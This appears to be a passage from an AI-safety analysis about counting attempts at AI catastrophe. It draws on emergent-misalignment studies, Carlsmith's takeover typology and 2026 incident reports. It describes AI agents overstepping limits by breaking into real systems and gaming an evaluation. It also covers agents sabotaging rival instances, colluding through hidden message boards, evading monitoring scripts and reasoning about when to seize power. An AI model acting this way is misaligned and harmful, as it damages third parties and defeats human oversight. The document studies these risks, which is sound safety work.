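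Tags miss many relationships. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) that fewer than 30% of models on the site have a listed parent. Researchers are trying to work out ancestry from the weights instead, but this work is at an early stage. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tests its method on five trees of seven or nine small models each.

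Duplicates have the opposite effect on the count. *ZipLLM* (2025) reports that about 1.18 million of the 5.6 million model files on Hugging Face were exact copies of other files, often because users had re-uploaded a model unchanged. Quantised copies are harder to spot because the site has no single label for them, so *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched models' names and tags for terms that suggested quantisation.

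An undated table on Hugging Face divides 134,553 Qwen derivatives by type:

| Type of derivative | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters (small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves) | 94,320 | 70% |
| Fine-tunes | 28,908 | 21% |
| Quantised copies | 9,564 | 7% |
| Other | 1,761 | 1% |

An adapter also comes from further training, so it counts as a fine-tune here. The figure for the share of compressed copies may be too low. The AI Wire reports 28,531 Qwen models in GGUF, a file format often used for quantised models, and Qwen itself published only 54 of them. If the August total of 151,448 includes all 28,531, they make up 19% of it.

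Lambert and Brand exclude such repackaged copies, along with any derivative that has five or fewer downloads, but they still think spam uploads distorted their figures for June 2024. They wanted to know which companies' models other people build on, and copies only add noise to that measure. Copies are mostly noise in a count of attempts too, since an exact copy has a dangerous flaw only if the original does. A copy may put the model in more hands, but that affects the number of running instances rather than the number of attempts.

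### The European Commission's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of each general-purpose model, so applying it requires deciding when a modified model counts as a new one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), somebody who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third as much computation as training the original.

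A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations would therefore become a new model once another company had trained it further with more than 3 × 10^24 operations. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission instead uses a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models.

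The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a large model takes more computation than training a small one on the same data. A fixed threshold would treat the same modification differently depending on the size of the model. The Commission also reasons that the original developer can't be expected to foresee how such a big modification would affect systemic risk, so the modifier should assess it. For a model without systemic risk, the modifier, as the new provider, only has to document the modification.

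Who does the training also matters under the guidelines. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explains that further training by the original provider never creates a new model, however much training it does. If Alibaba trained a Qwen model further, using half as much computation as the original training, it would still have one model, but another company that did the same would have made a second. This is a sensible way to decide who must give regulators documentation, but the danger of the resulting model doesn't depend on who trained it.

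Very few modified models count as new under this rule. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and the guidelines say that few modifications may pass the test at present. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the Commission may change the test as people use more computation to modify models. For now, counting attempts by this rule would probably exclude nearly all of the 151,448 Qwen derivatives.

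### Small changes with wide effects

The Commission's test assumes that the amount of training indicates how much a model has changed. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect, first reported in February 2025, that doesn't fit this assumption. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. As expected, the new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Some said that AIs should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology.

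Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They measured it by asking the model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and having another AI model score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. A fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time.

Comparison models trained on secure code did not behave similarly, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Whether the insecure code made a model broadly misaligned therefore depended on the apparent intent behind it. A third set of models, trained to stop refusing harmful requests, complied with such requests but did not become broadly misaligned, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused them.

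A small amount of training can undermine safety by weakening a model's safeguards against misuse, or by changing how the model behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

If each of the 6,000 examples contained 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the original model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, the fine-tune would take roughly 0.00006% of the original computation, since both kinds of training use about the same amount per token. It would have to be more than 500,000 times larger to reach the one-third threshold. A fine-tune can therefore change systemic risk in a way that meets the guidelines' general description of a new model, yet fall far short of the Commission's numerical test. Conversely, a company might use half the original computation to teach a model several new languages, which would pass the test without making the model any less safe.

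Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked after seeing the answers, because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that a single rate doesn't show in what way a model is misaligned.

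Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found the effect again. They then trained 12 open models on about 5,400 examples of insecure code, twice each with different random seeds, and compared them with versions trained on secure code. Only two, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model with 671 billion, became significantly more misaligned both times. Three others did so with one seed but not the other, so two fine-tunes with the same data and settings can be different attempts.

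The two studies produce similar percentages, but they measure different things. The original 20% is a share of one model's answers, while two out of 12, or 17%, is a share of models. The first figure can't serve as the probability that a fine-tune goes wrong, because a model that gives malicious answers a fifth of the time has certainly changed. The second is closer to that probability, but it applies only to people who train on insecure code, which most don't do on purpose. The risk also depends on the training data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model went from 0% to 40.7% misaligned answers after training on risky financial data.

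Schreiber and Goldstein think the effect mostly comes from training for too long. In five of the seven cases where it appeared, they could have stopped training after the model had learned at least 90% of the task but before it became measurably misaligned. One DeepSeek run was still safe at step 8 of 40 and deteriorated sharply afterwards. Results from a smaller Qwen model had led Betley and colleagues to doubt that stopping early would work. If Schreiber and Goldstein are right, someone could upload two checkpoints from the same short fine-tuning run, and only the later one would be a new attempt.

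Inspecting the training data may not show whether a fine-tune will make a model misaligned. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in Nature in April 2026, describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated number sequences. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and found that training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned.

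### Two conditions for a separate attempt

A fine-tune should count as a separate attempt when it changes the property the model's safety depends on and the model is capable enough for that change to matter.

Whether a fine-tune meets the first condition depends on why people consider the original model safe. If the reason is that it refuses to help with weapons, any training that weakens its refusals meets the condition. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which even harmless training made models somewhat more likely to give harmful responses, so this could include a lot of ordinary fine-tuning. If the reason is that the model has no harmful aims, only training that alters its aims counts. If the reason is that it is too weak to do serious damage, a fine-tune that changes only its manners or values does not count.

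The second condition excludes most model downloads, because a misaligned model that can barely hold a conversation isn't a critical attempt. By Hugging Face's count, models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads, and models above 100 billion for 1%, though size is only a rough guide to capability.

The next table applies the conditions to the Qwen family. It treats compressed copies as unchanged, although quantising a model might occasionally affect its behaviour. There is no census of how many fine-tunes change a safety property, so the one-in-ten figure is invented. The last row assumes that derivatives are spread across model sizes in the same way as downloads.

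| Qwen derivatives | Number |
|---|---|
| All derivatives on Hugging Face | 151,448 |
| Without the GGUF copies | about 123,000 |
| Those that change the safety property, if one in ten does | about 12,000 |
| Those that also come from a model above 100 billion parameters, if 1% do | about 120 |

Multiplying the two shares assumes that the conditions are unrelated, which they may not be. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, larger models were more prone to emergent misalignment. If half of the fine-tunes of large models changed the safety property, rather than one in ten, the figure in the last row would be about 610.

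Even these fine-tunes wouldn't be fully independent attempts, because they share ancestors. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned it would be on particular questions afterwards. Horwitz and colleagues estimated how well models derived from Mistral-7B would do on a truthfulness test by averaging the scores of each model's nearest relatives, and the estimates were surprisingly accurate. A weakness in one base model could therefore appear in many of its fine-tunes.

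The capability condition applies to whole branches of the family at once. If no current Qwen model could disempower humanity, whatever its aims, then none of the family's derivatives is a critical attempt of that kind, however many are misaligned. But a fine-tune is usually about as capable as its parent, so once a base model met the condition, nearly all of its derivatives would too. People added between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, according to Hugging Face's report as quoted by Constellation Research. If a tenth of those came from the new model, it would have about 600 within a month, and only the first condition could still exclude any of them.

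## One running copy as one attempt: Carlsmith on what counts as a single agent

Running instances of one model may share a goal and pursue it together, in which case a million of them could amount to a single attempt to overpower humanity. This complicates counting by instance, which otherwise seems natural because instances would carry out any AI takeover. Carlsmith's 2024 essay on first critical tries includes a rule for deciding when many instances are one agent, and distinguishes four ways in which AIs could become able to take over.

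### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

An AI, or a set of AIs, has a decisive strategic advantage if its attempt to disempower humanity would succeed. Before any AIs have this advantage, people can rely on them being too weak to take over, but afterwards people have to rely on them choosing not to. Carlsmith therefore places the first critical try at the point when such an advantage first appears. He distinguishes four types of decisive strategic advantage.

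| Type of advantage | What disaster requires | How avoidable Carlsmith thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral: one agent could take over without help from other AIs | That agent tries | Avoidable, if the rest of the world stays powerful enough relative to each agent |
| Coordination: a set of agents could take over by working together, and is able to do so | All of them try, and they coordinate | Harder to avoid, though people could rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, or stop AIs from coordinating |
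| Short-term correlation: humans would lose power if a set of agents all sought it within a short period, even separately | All of them do so within that period | Hardest to avoid, because keeping the agents apart isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation: the same, over a long period | All of them do so within that period | Easier than the short-term type, because people have more time to notice and correct each case |

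Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single agent from ever being in a position to take over. This would be hard if an agent could gain power very quickly by copying or improving itself, or if it started far ahead of everyone else.

Preventing a unilateral advantage may create a coordination advantage. Suppose that only other powerful AIs can restrain a powerful agent. One defends computer networks against it, another supervises its work, and a third runs a rival army. These AIs and the agent they restrain may together have enough power to take over, though they might be unable to coordinate, for instance because they can't communicate privately. People could also restrain AIs with tools whose workings they can check, or with AI systems that aren't agents. Even so, Carlsmith thinks some set of AIs will probably reach a coordination advantage eventually if development continues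 unabated.

In the two correlation cases, the AIs needn't cooperate. One agent might escape from its developer and spread across server farms in one country. Another might later do the same elsewhere without having heard of the first. If this happened often enough and people failed to contain the agents, humans could lose control even while the AIs were fighting each other. Two escapes six months apart would be easier to deal with than two in the same week.

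Many AIs are unlikely to seek power at exactly the same moment by chance, but Carlsmith describes several things that could bring their attempts closer together. A war or natural disaster could make a power grab more promising for many of them at once. One AI's visible attempt could also prompt others to join in, either to get a share of the gains or because its capture would leave them worse off.

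The date of the first critical try depends on which of these types is meant. At some point, AIs might be able to defeat humanity if they all sought power in the same month, even though no single agent could. A developer watching for the first model able to take over by itself would miss that earlier try. Carlsmith adds that people may not know when a first critical try is happening, and that there may be no sharp first one, because each new AI might have a slightly better chance of taking over than the last.

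A commenter on the essay thinks humans could lose control before any AI has a decisive strategic advantage, because growing AI capability may itself work against meaningful human control. The commenter sees the critical step as starting a new process that people can't or won't stop when it goes badly. On this view, an attempt could be an economic change that no particular AI caused.

### A million copies and one agent

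All four types depend on what counts as one agent. Carlsmith gives a rule in a footnote, though he says he hasn't worked it out in detail. Instances are roughly a single agent if they work towards the same impartial consequences and share a lineage, or causal history. An impartial goal doesn't depend on who holds it. For example, wanting there to be more forests is impartial, but wanting to own one is not.

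The rule gives these results:

- Copies of the same weights with the same impartial goals are one agent.
- An updated model that keeps those goals is still the same agent.
- So is a new AI that an older one has trained to share its goals.
- AIs from two companies are two agents, even if their goals are similar.
- Copies that each care about their own fate are separate agents.

Carlsmith compares this with human clones. Your clones count as you if you are altruistic, but not if you are selfish. However, a friend who shares your altruistic values is still a different person.

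An agent in this sense can include many instances, and even more than one released model. Anthropic gave Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same underlying weights, so copies of both products would be one agent if they had the same impartial goals. A series of releases could also be one agent. If copies of one model had selfish goals, each copy would be a separate agent.

This makes a unilateral advantage harder to prevent than it first appears. A company might show that no single copy of its model could defeat its security team, then run a hundred thousand copies that together could. Those copies are one agent with a unilateral advantage if they share an impartial goal, but they have at most a coordination advantage if each has selfish goals. Carlsmith says his discussion applies to many ways of counting agents. This seems right for the list as a whole, since the possible takeovers are the same however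 we classify them. But the probability of any one type depends on how we count agents, so someone who puts the chance of a unilateral takeover at 5% has to say whether that includes a takeover by a million copies.

The lineage condition is the less obvious half of the rule, because two AIs from different companies that want exactly the same outcome have as much reason to help each other as two copies do. Lineage may matter mainly because a copy can be more confident that another copy shares its goals, while unrelated AIs would have to find out. It is also unclear whether two models share a lineage when one is trained on the other's outputs, since it then partly descends from the other.

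### Selfish goals and opposed tasks

Carlsmith points out that large groups of people, such as whole countries, may already be able to overpower others if they all cooperate. He asks how much of our comfort with this comes from people's good values and how much from other factors. One such factor is probably that millions of people rarely agree on a plan. Copies of an AI might agree more easily, even if each is selfish.

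Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight AI agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and sold them at prices they chose, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still colluded after Anthropic removed all direct communication, using a public list to match prices to the penny.

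By Carlsmith's rule these sellers were separate agents, but they acted together because each of them gained from it. Their use of a public price list suggests that closing private channels may not prevent a coordination advantage. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the others, agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered their overall rewards. Being alike therefore doesn't guarantee that selfish agents will cooperate.

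Inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use, Anthropic also tested copies with opposed tasks. It ran three instances of the same model and told each to rewrite one shared program in a different programming language. At first none of them knew about the others. Every model tested quickly assumed the other instances were obstructing it on purpose, and sabotaged them. Instances disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another instance's work. One instance of Opus 4.6 planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

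Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model. Most episodes with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 ended with one instance locking out the others, or without any settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although in some of these one instance first won by force and then gave back the access it had taken.

The fights support Carlsmith's view that a shared origin isn't enough to make copies one agent. The truces are harder to classify, because the instances began with separate aims, which makes them three agents, but had set those aims aside by the end. They often cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a contest between the languages. The instance working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions when Rust won.

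Carlsmith's rule therefore needs to specify whether the goals that count are the ones in an instance's instructions or the ones that determine what it does when instructions conflict. The second kind matters more for takeover risk, since an AI seizing power might well have abandoned its assigned task. Copies that fight over a programming language could still cooperate if they all had a chance at something they wanted more. Such fights are an unreliable way to keep copies in check, especially since the most capable model in this experiment almost always made peace.

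### Shared goals without a shared mind

Even copies that share a goal may work together badly. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four instances of a model had to choose between two options in decisions such as hiring or buying property. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each instance also knew facts the others didn't, and together these favoured the right one. A single instance with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 instances did so about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%.

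Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes a larger group. The start-up investor and a partner company put 50 instances of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol into the video game Minecraft for three hours, with the single goal of building a thriving civilisation. The instances cut down almost every tree within reach in 90 seconds. They spent the rest of the run in crowded shelters, rationing food under written rules and permits. The instance listed first in the directory became the leader. The group sent about 5,900 messages during the run.

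If the goal they received was also their deepest goal, these 50 instances would be one agent under Carlsmith's rule. But they needed leaders and paperwork, much as 50 people would. So we learn little about how powerful a group of copies is by counting it as one agent. A thousand copies could have far more computing power than one copy and still lose to a smaller, better organised opponent.

Working together added little in one of Anthropic's tests, in which 45 coordinating instances of Mythos Preview searched software for security flaws. They found 266, compared with 21 for instances working separately, but they processed about four times as much text and were free to search more of the code. In the parts of the code that both groups searched, the two groups found about as many flaws for the same amount of text. Groups of AIs have done better elsewhere, and Y Combinator credits swarms of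 a thousand agents with solving hundreds of open mathematical problems. When one project runs a thousand copies of a popular model, the total running at once may be higher, since many other users may be running it too.

Coordination between agents has already contributed to real harm. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes how OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. They had broken into an internal system for distributing software and used file names there as a hidden message board. Some then used attack methods that others had posted, and one justified continuing on the grounds that its peers were doing it.

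Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, suggests that the swarm could be considered an agent, and one less aligned than its members. Carlsmith instead uses each instance's goals to decide what counts as a single agent. If every instance wanted to pass its own test, there were many agents with a common interest, and the message board let them coordinate.

The evidence has limits. Agents would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have attracted misaligned agents more than it created them. OpenAI had also deliberately turned off monitoring for these evaluations and used models with weakened refusals. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under the direction of other agents made them more willing to defer to the group. If so, the training that makes copies useful as a team could also make a coordination advantage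 more likely.

### Copies that fail together

Copies of a model differ only in their context and in the software around them, so they often make the same choice where people would make different ones. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 instances started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their version of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a group of instances to create something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

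Copies that behave alike can do damage when they share a resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they all wrote programs that requested access up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. No agent was trying to block the others, and a single agent doing the same thing might have caused little trouble. Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different histories and come from different companies.

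But copies don't always act alike. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute carried out 43 runs of Mythos 5. In nine of them (21%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anderson reports that some instances used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs, so the runs weren't fully separate.

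How much this variety helps depends on how many copies a takeover requires. Suppose three copies each have a 10% chance of trying to take over. If they decide independently, there is a 27% chance that at least one tries and a 0.1% chance that all three do. If one shared cause decides what they all do, both chances are 10%. Similarity between copies lowers the risk when any one of them could succeed alone, and raises it when all of them are needed.

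Anderson describes two ways many copies could start behaving badly at once without a long-standing plan. A misaligned idea could spread from one agent to another, although Anderson cites research finding this easy to prevent so far. Or something in a shared environment, such as a developer's main code repository, could set off the same bad behaviour in every copy that encounters it. Anderson recommends always monitoring an agent with a different model, preferably from a different family, so that one flaw is less likely to affect both.

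Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report uses an even smaller unit than the instance. As thezvi explains, it defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation in a particular context, and risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from all such computations despite safeguards. A copy can therefore be aligned in one task and misaligned in the next. thezvi accepts that the harms can in principle be added up but sees no way to calculate the sum.

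The report distinguishes misalignment that appears only in narrow contexts from misalignment that appears nearly everywhere, which testing would probably reveal. thezvi doubts that the narrow kind is much less dangerous. An AI might be misaligned only when it is confident it isn't in a test, or when it has enough leverage to gain a great deal. Many copies could meet either condition at about the same time, which would produce Carlsmith's short-term correlation even if every copy had behaved well in testing.

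### The AI's own single attempt

The critical attempts discussed so far have been human attempts to build or use AI safely. A takeover attempt would be made by an AI, which might also have only one chance. If it failed, people could shut it down, change how they train its successors, and take the danger more seriously.

This is somewhat reassuring, because *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* argues that the number of tries makes a huge difference to how manageable a project is. Taking over the world would be new to an AI too. It couldn't rehearse the whole plan without alerting people, and its simulations might leave out something important, as NASA's tests did for Mars Observer.

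But as one of Yudkowsky's commenters said about war, attack and defence each get a single try, and one side still often wins. The AI may also be able to choose its moment. Having only one try is a handicap only if the AI might lose, and an AI with a decisive strategic advantage would succeed by definition.

Such an AI has to decide whether to act now or wait. Say it values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0, and waiting at *w*. If its chance of success today is *q*, it does better to act now only when *q* is greater than *w*. Suppose two AIs each have a 30% chance today. The first expects its successors to share its goals and to have a 90% chance later, so its *w* is 0.9 and it waits. The second expects its developer to replace it soon with a model that has different goals. Its *w* might be 0.05, so it acts now, though it will probably fail.

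Only the second AI gives people a warning they can learn from. Carlsmith's rule helps explain why, because it treats the patient AI and its successors as one agent, whose single attempt may come several generations later. Preventing models from passing their goals to their successors would reduce the value of waiting. This could make early attempts more likely, but less likely to succeed.

A failed attempt may also not be the last. Even if an instance that people catch never runs again, other copies may keep running, and their developer may have commercial reasons to keep using them. OpenAI once cleared its agents' message board without realising what it was, and the agents later set up another. Anderson expects any process that removes groups of rogue agents to leave behind the most persistent and best hidden ones. If people learned nothing from these attempts, even a small risk from each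 would add up over a long series.

Repetition can help people too, because each attempt is a chance to catch the AI. thezvi describes a similar argument in Anthropic's Risk Report, that a model would have to think so much about a harmful plan before succeeding even once that someone would notice. If an AI needed a hundred episodes to prepare and monitors had an independent 5% chance of catching it in each, they would catch it 99.4% of the time. But a monitor that cannot recognise the plan will miss it in all hundred episodes. thezvi is sceptical of Anthropic's argument, partly because the dangerous behaviour may not look very different from misbehaviour that developers already detect and tolerate.

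## One episode as one attempt: rare behaviour and Anthropic's 2026 incidents

An episode is the smallest of the six units and by far the most numerous. Widely used AI models answer billions of queries a day, so a tiny risk per episode can add up quickly. If each of a billion daily episodes carried an independent one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe that day would be 63%.

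Developers can't run a billion tests before a release to measure such a small risk, but they can extrapolate from fewer tests or search records of past episodes for failures. Anthropic's researchers have tried both. Their searches in 2026 found failure rates of 1 in 23,500 and 1 in 69 million, depending on the episodes counted. In a simulated test they built afterwards, one model did severe harm in 82% of runs.

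### How likely one query is to go wrong

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request ninety-nine times and comply the hundredth time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model's response shows a particular behaviour. Researchers can estimate it by sending the same query many times and recording the share of responses that show the behaviour. This is more informative than a single pass or fail, because a query with an elicitation probability of 1% has a 99% chance of looking safe in a single test.

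Some queries are much more dangerous than others, and Jones and colleagues use three measures of the risk from a set of *n* queries:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour when the model answers each of them once.

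The aggregate risk comes from the formula for independent attempts, with a separate probability for each query.

The three measures can give very different impressions of the same model. Suppose 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.001%. The worst-query risk is only 0.001%, and no query is above the 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%, and there is no particular query for the developer to block. If instead one query has an elicitation probability of 63% and the others have a probability of zero, the aggregate risk is the same, but the developer can remove it by blocking that query.

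### From a small test to a large deployment

A small test can miss most of the risk because the most dangerous queries are rare. To estimate how dangerous they are, Jones and colleagues borrow a method from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, where ln is the natural logarithm:

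score = −ln(−ln *p*)

A higher probability gives a higher score. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it to the score that only one query in *n* would exceed, and convert that score back into a probability.

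On this scale, a straight line means that −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. The table shows an invented example in which −ln *p* halves each time.

| Number of queries | −ln *p* | Elicitation probability that one query in this many exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

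If a developer tested this model with 1,000 queries and one response to each, it would have about a 1% chance of seeing the behaviour. With 100,000 queries, the chance would be about 60%. Roughly 70% of the risk comes from the most dangerous 0.01% of queries, and a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of those. The average elicitation probability in a typical small test would therefore be much lower than the average across all queries.

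To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They calculated how likely several Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer to each query, then used small samples of the queries to forecast the worst-query risk in larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

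The method was less accurate when Jones and colleagues included smaller samples. A little under three quarters of all the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. The remaining forecasts must therefore have been off by a factor of thousands on average, though many of the probabilities were tiny.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers a false sense of security. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

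Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour closer to concerns about AI takeover. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants with different jobs and personalities, and asked a model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. However, a model that picks power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions may not seek power when it has the chance.

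The forecasts also depend on only ten scores, so a different sample of queries can change them considerably. Jones and colleagues never forecast across more than a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. They assume that real queries resemble the test queries, although attackers adapt to a model and people find new uses for it.

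A query is also much simpler than many episodes. Jones and colleagues measured single responses, but an agent may take thousands of actions in one episode, and each action affects what it does next.

### Four incidents and seven runs

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the results of the search, which covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. An evaluation run is a single test session in which a model works on a task while the developer logs its actions (Fortune, 2026), so each run is one episode.

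Anthropic found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The incidents involved six runs, because four runs of the same test all led to the same company.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, which had happened in January. The July search had missed the transcripts (records) of a set of runs that also had internet access, which Anthropic found while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, many tests unrelated to hacking, and logs from subagents (helpers a model uses for parts of a task). A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

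The number of failures depends on the unit:

| Unit | Number involved |
|---|---|
| Developer | 1 |
| Evaluation partner (an outside company that built the tests) | 1 |
| Model | 4 |
| Incident | 4 |
| Run | 7 |

Even the number of models is open to argument. The four were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6, and an internal research model. Only two of these were released models, or three if the early checkpoint counts as Opus 4.6. The number of victims also differs from the number of runs, since four runs affected one company and the run by Mythos 5 reached 15 outside systems.

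### Why the rates differ so much

Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. Seven runs out of 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, a rate almost 3,000 times lower. The seventh run doesn't belong in the first calculation because it came from the transcripts the July search missed.

Both rates are correct, but they describe different groups of episodes. The July search covered cybersecurity tests in which a model might have reached the internet, so an incident of this kind was possible. The larger search included many episodes in which nobody had asked the model to hack anything. Including them lowers the rate, much as counting parked aircraft would lower the number of accidents per aircraft. Anthropic made the larger search that wide to avoid missing incidents, so the transcripts in it aren't a representative sample of how people use Claude.

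The transcripts also vary greatly in length. Each of the seven runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, while a subagent's log may cover only a small part of one job. A rate per hour or per action would give yet another comparison, as an hourly rate does for short and long flights.

Anthropic also simulated the situation with a hacking exercise that could only be completed by going outside its permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Severe harm here included faking an identity or deceiving a person, as well as breaking into someone else's system, which is a broader definition than the one used for the four incidents.

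Anthropic warns against taking these percentages at face value. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the percentages. The newer models acted harmfully only when they had said they believed, correctly, that the environment was a simulation.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found another rate when it tested Mythos 5, which went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models, including these 43. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the exercise in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44. The overall rate is 8%, but it depends heavily on how many of the runs used Mythos 5.

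The table shows which question each rate answers.

| Rate | Question |
|---|---|
| 1 in 69 million | How common were these runs among all the transcripts Anthropic searched? |
| 1 in 23,500 | How common were they among cybersecurity tests with possible internet access? |
| 21% | How often did Mythos 5 take unsanctioned actions in one difficult AISI exercise with open internet access? |
| 82% | How often did Mythos 5 do severe harm in a simulated exercise that it couldn't complete within the rules? |
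| 31% and 33% | How often did Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do so in that exercise? |

The last three rates are conditional on a situation that favours bad behaviour, while the first two also reflect how rarely such a situation arises. In general, the rate across a group of episodes is

chance of the situation × chance of harm in that situation

If models did harm in 30% of such situations, for example, six harmful runs would suggest that about 20 of the 141,006 runs contained one, or about 1 in 7,000. This is only an illustration, since behaviour in the simulation may not match behaviour elsewhere, but it shows how a model can have a high conditional rate of harm and a low overall rate. A developer can lower the overall rate without making the model any safer if they make the situation rarer, for instance by checking that a test has no internet access.

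A better model can also leave the expected number of incidents unchanged if people use it more. The drop from 82% to 33% divides the conditional rate by about 2.5, so the expected number of harmful runs would stay about the same if tests of this kind became 2.5 times as common.

These rates don't measure the risk in an ordinary conversation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that cybersecurity tests are unusually likely to produce such behaviour because they reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles. Developers also run them many thousands of times, without the safeguards against hacking that accompany released models. The rate in ordinary use could therefore be much lower than 1 in 23,500, but a company that used Claude for authorised hacking exercises without those safeguards might see a higher rate.

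### One run is a single draw

A transcript records only one of the ways a run could have gone. To study the others, Anthropic restarted models from chosen points in the original transcripts. This is similar to estimating an elicitation probability for one moment in an episode.

In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the internal research model had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. But when Anthropic reran the model from about that point, it stopped only around 5.5% of the time, which suggests that the original outcome was mostly luck. Mythos 5 went ahead with its harmful plan in about 77% of reruns from the point where it had committed to it, so its original outcome was typical.

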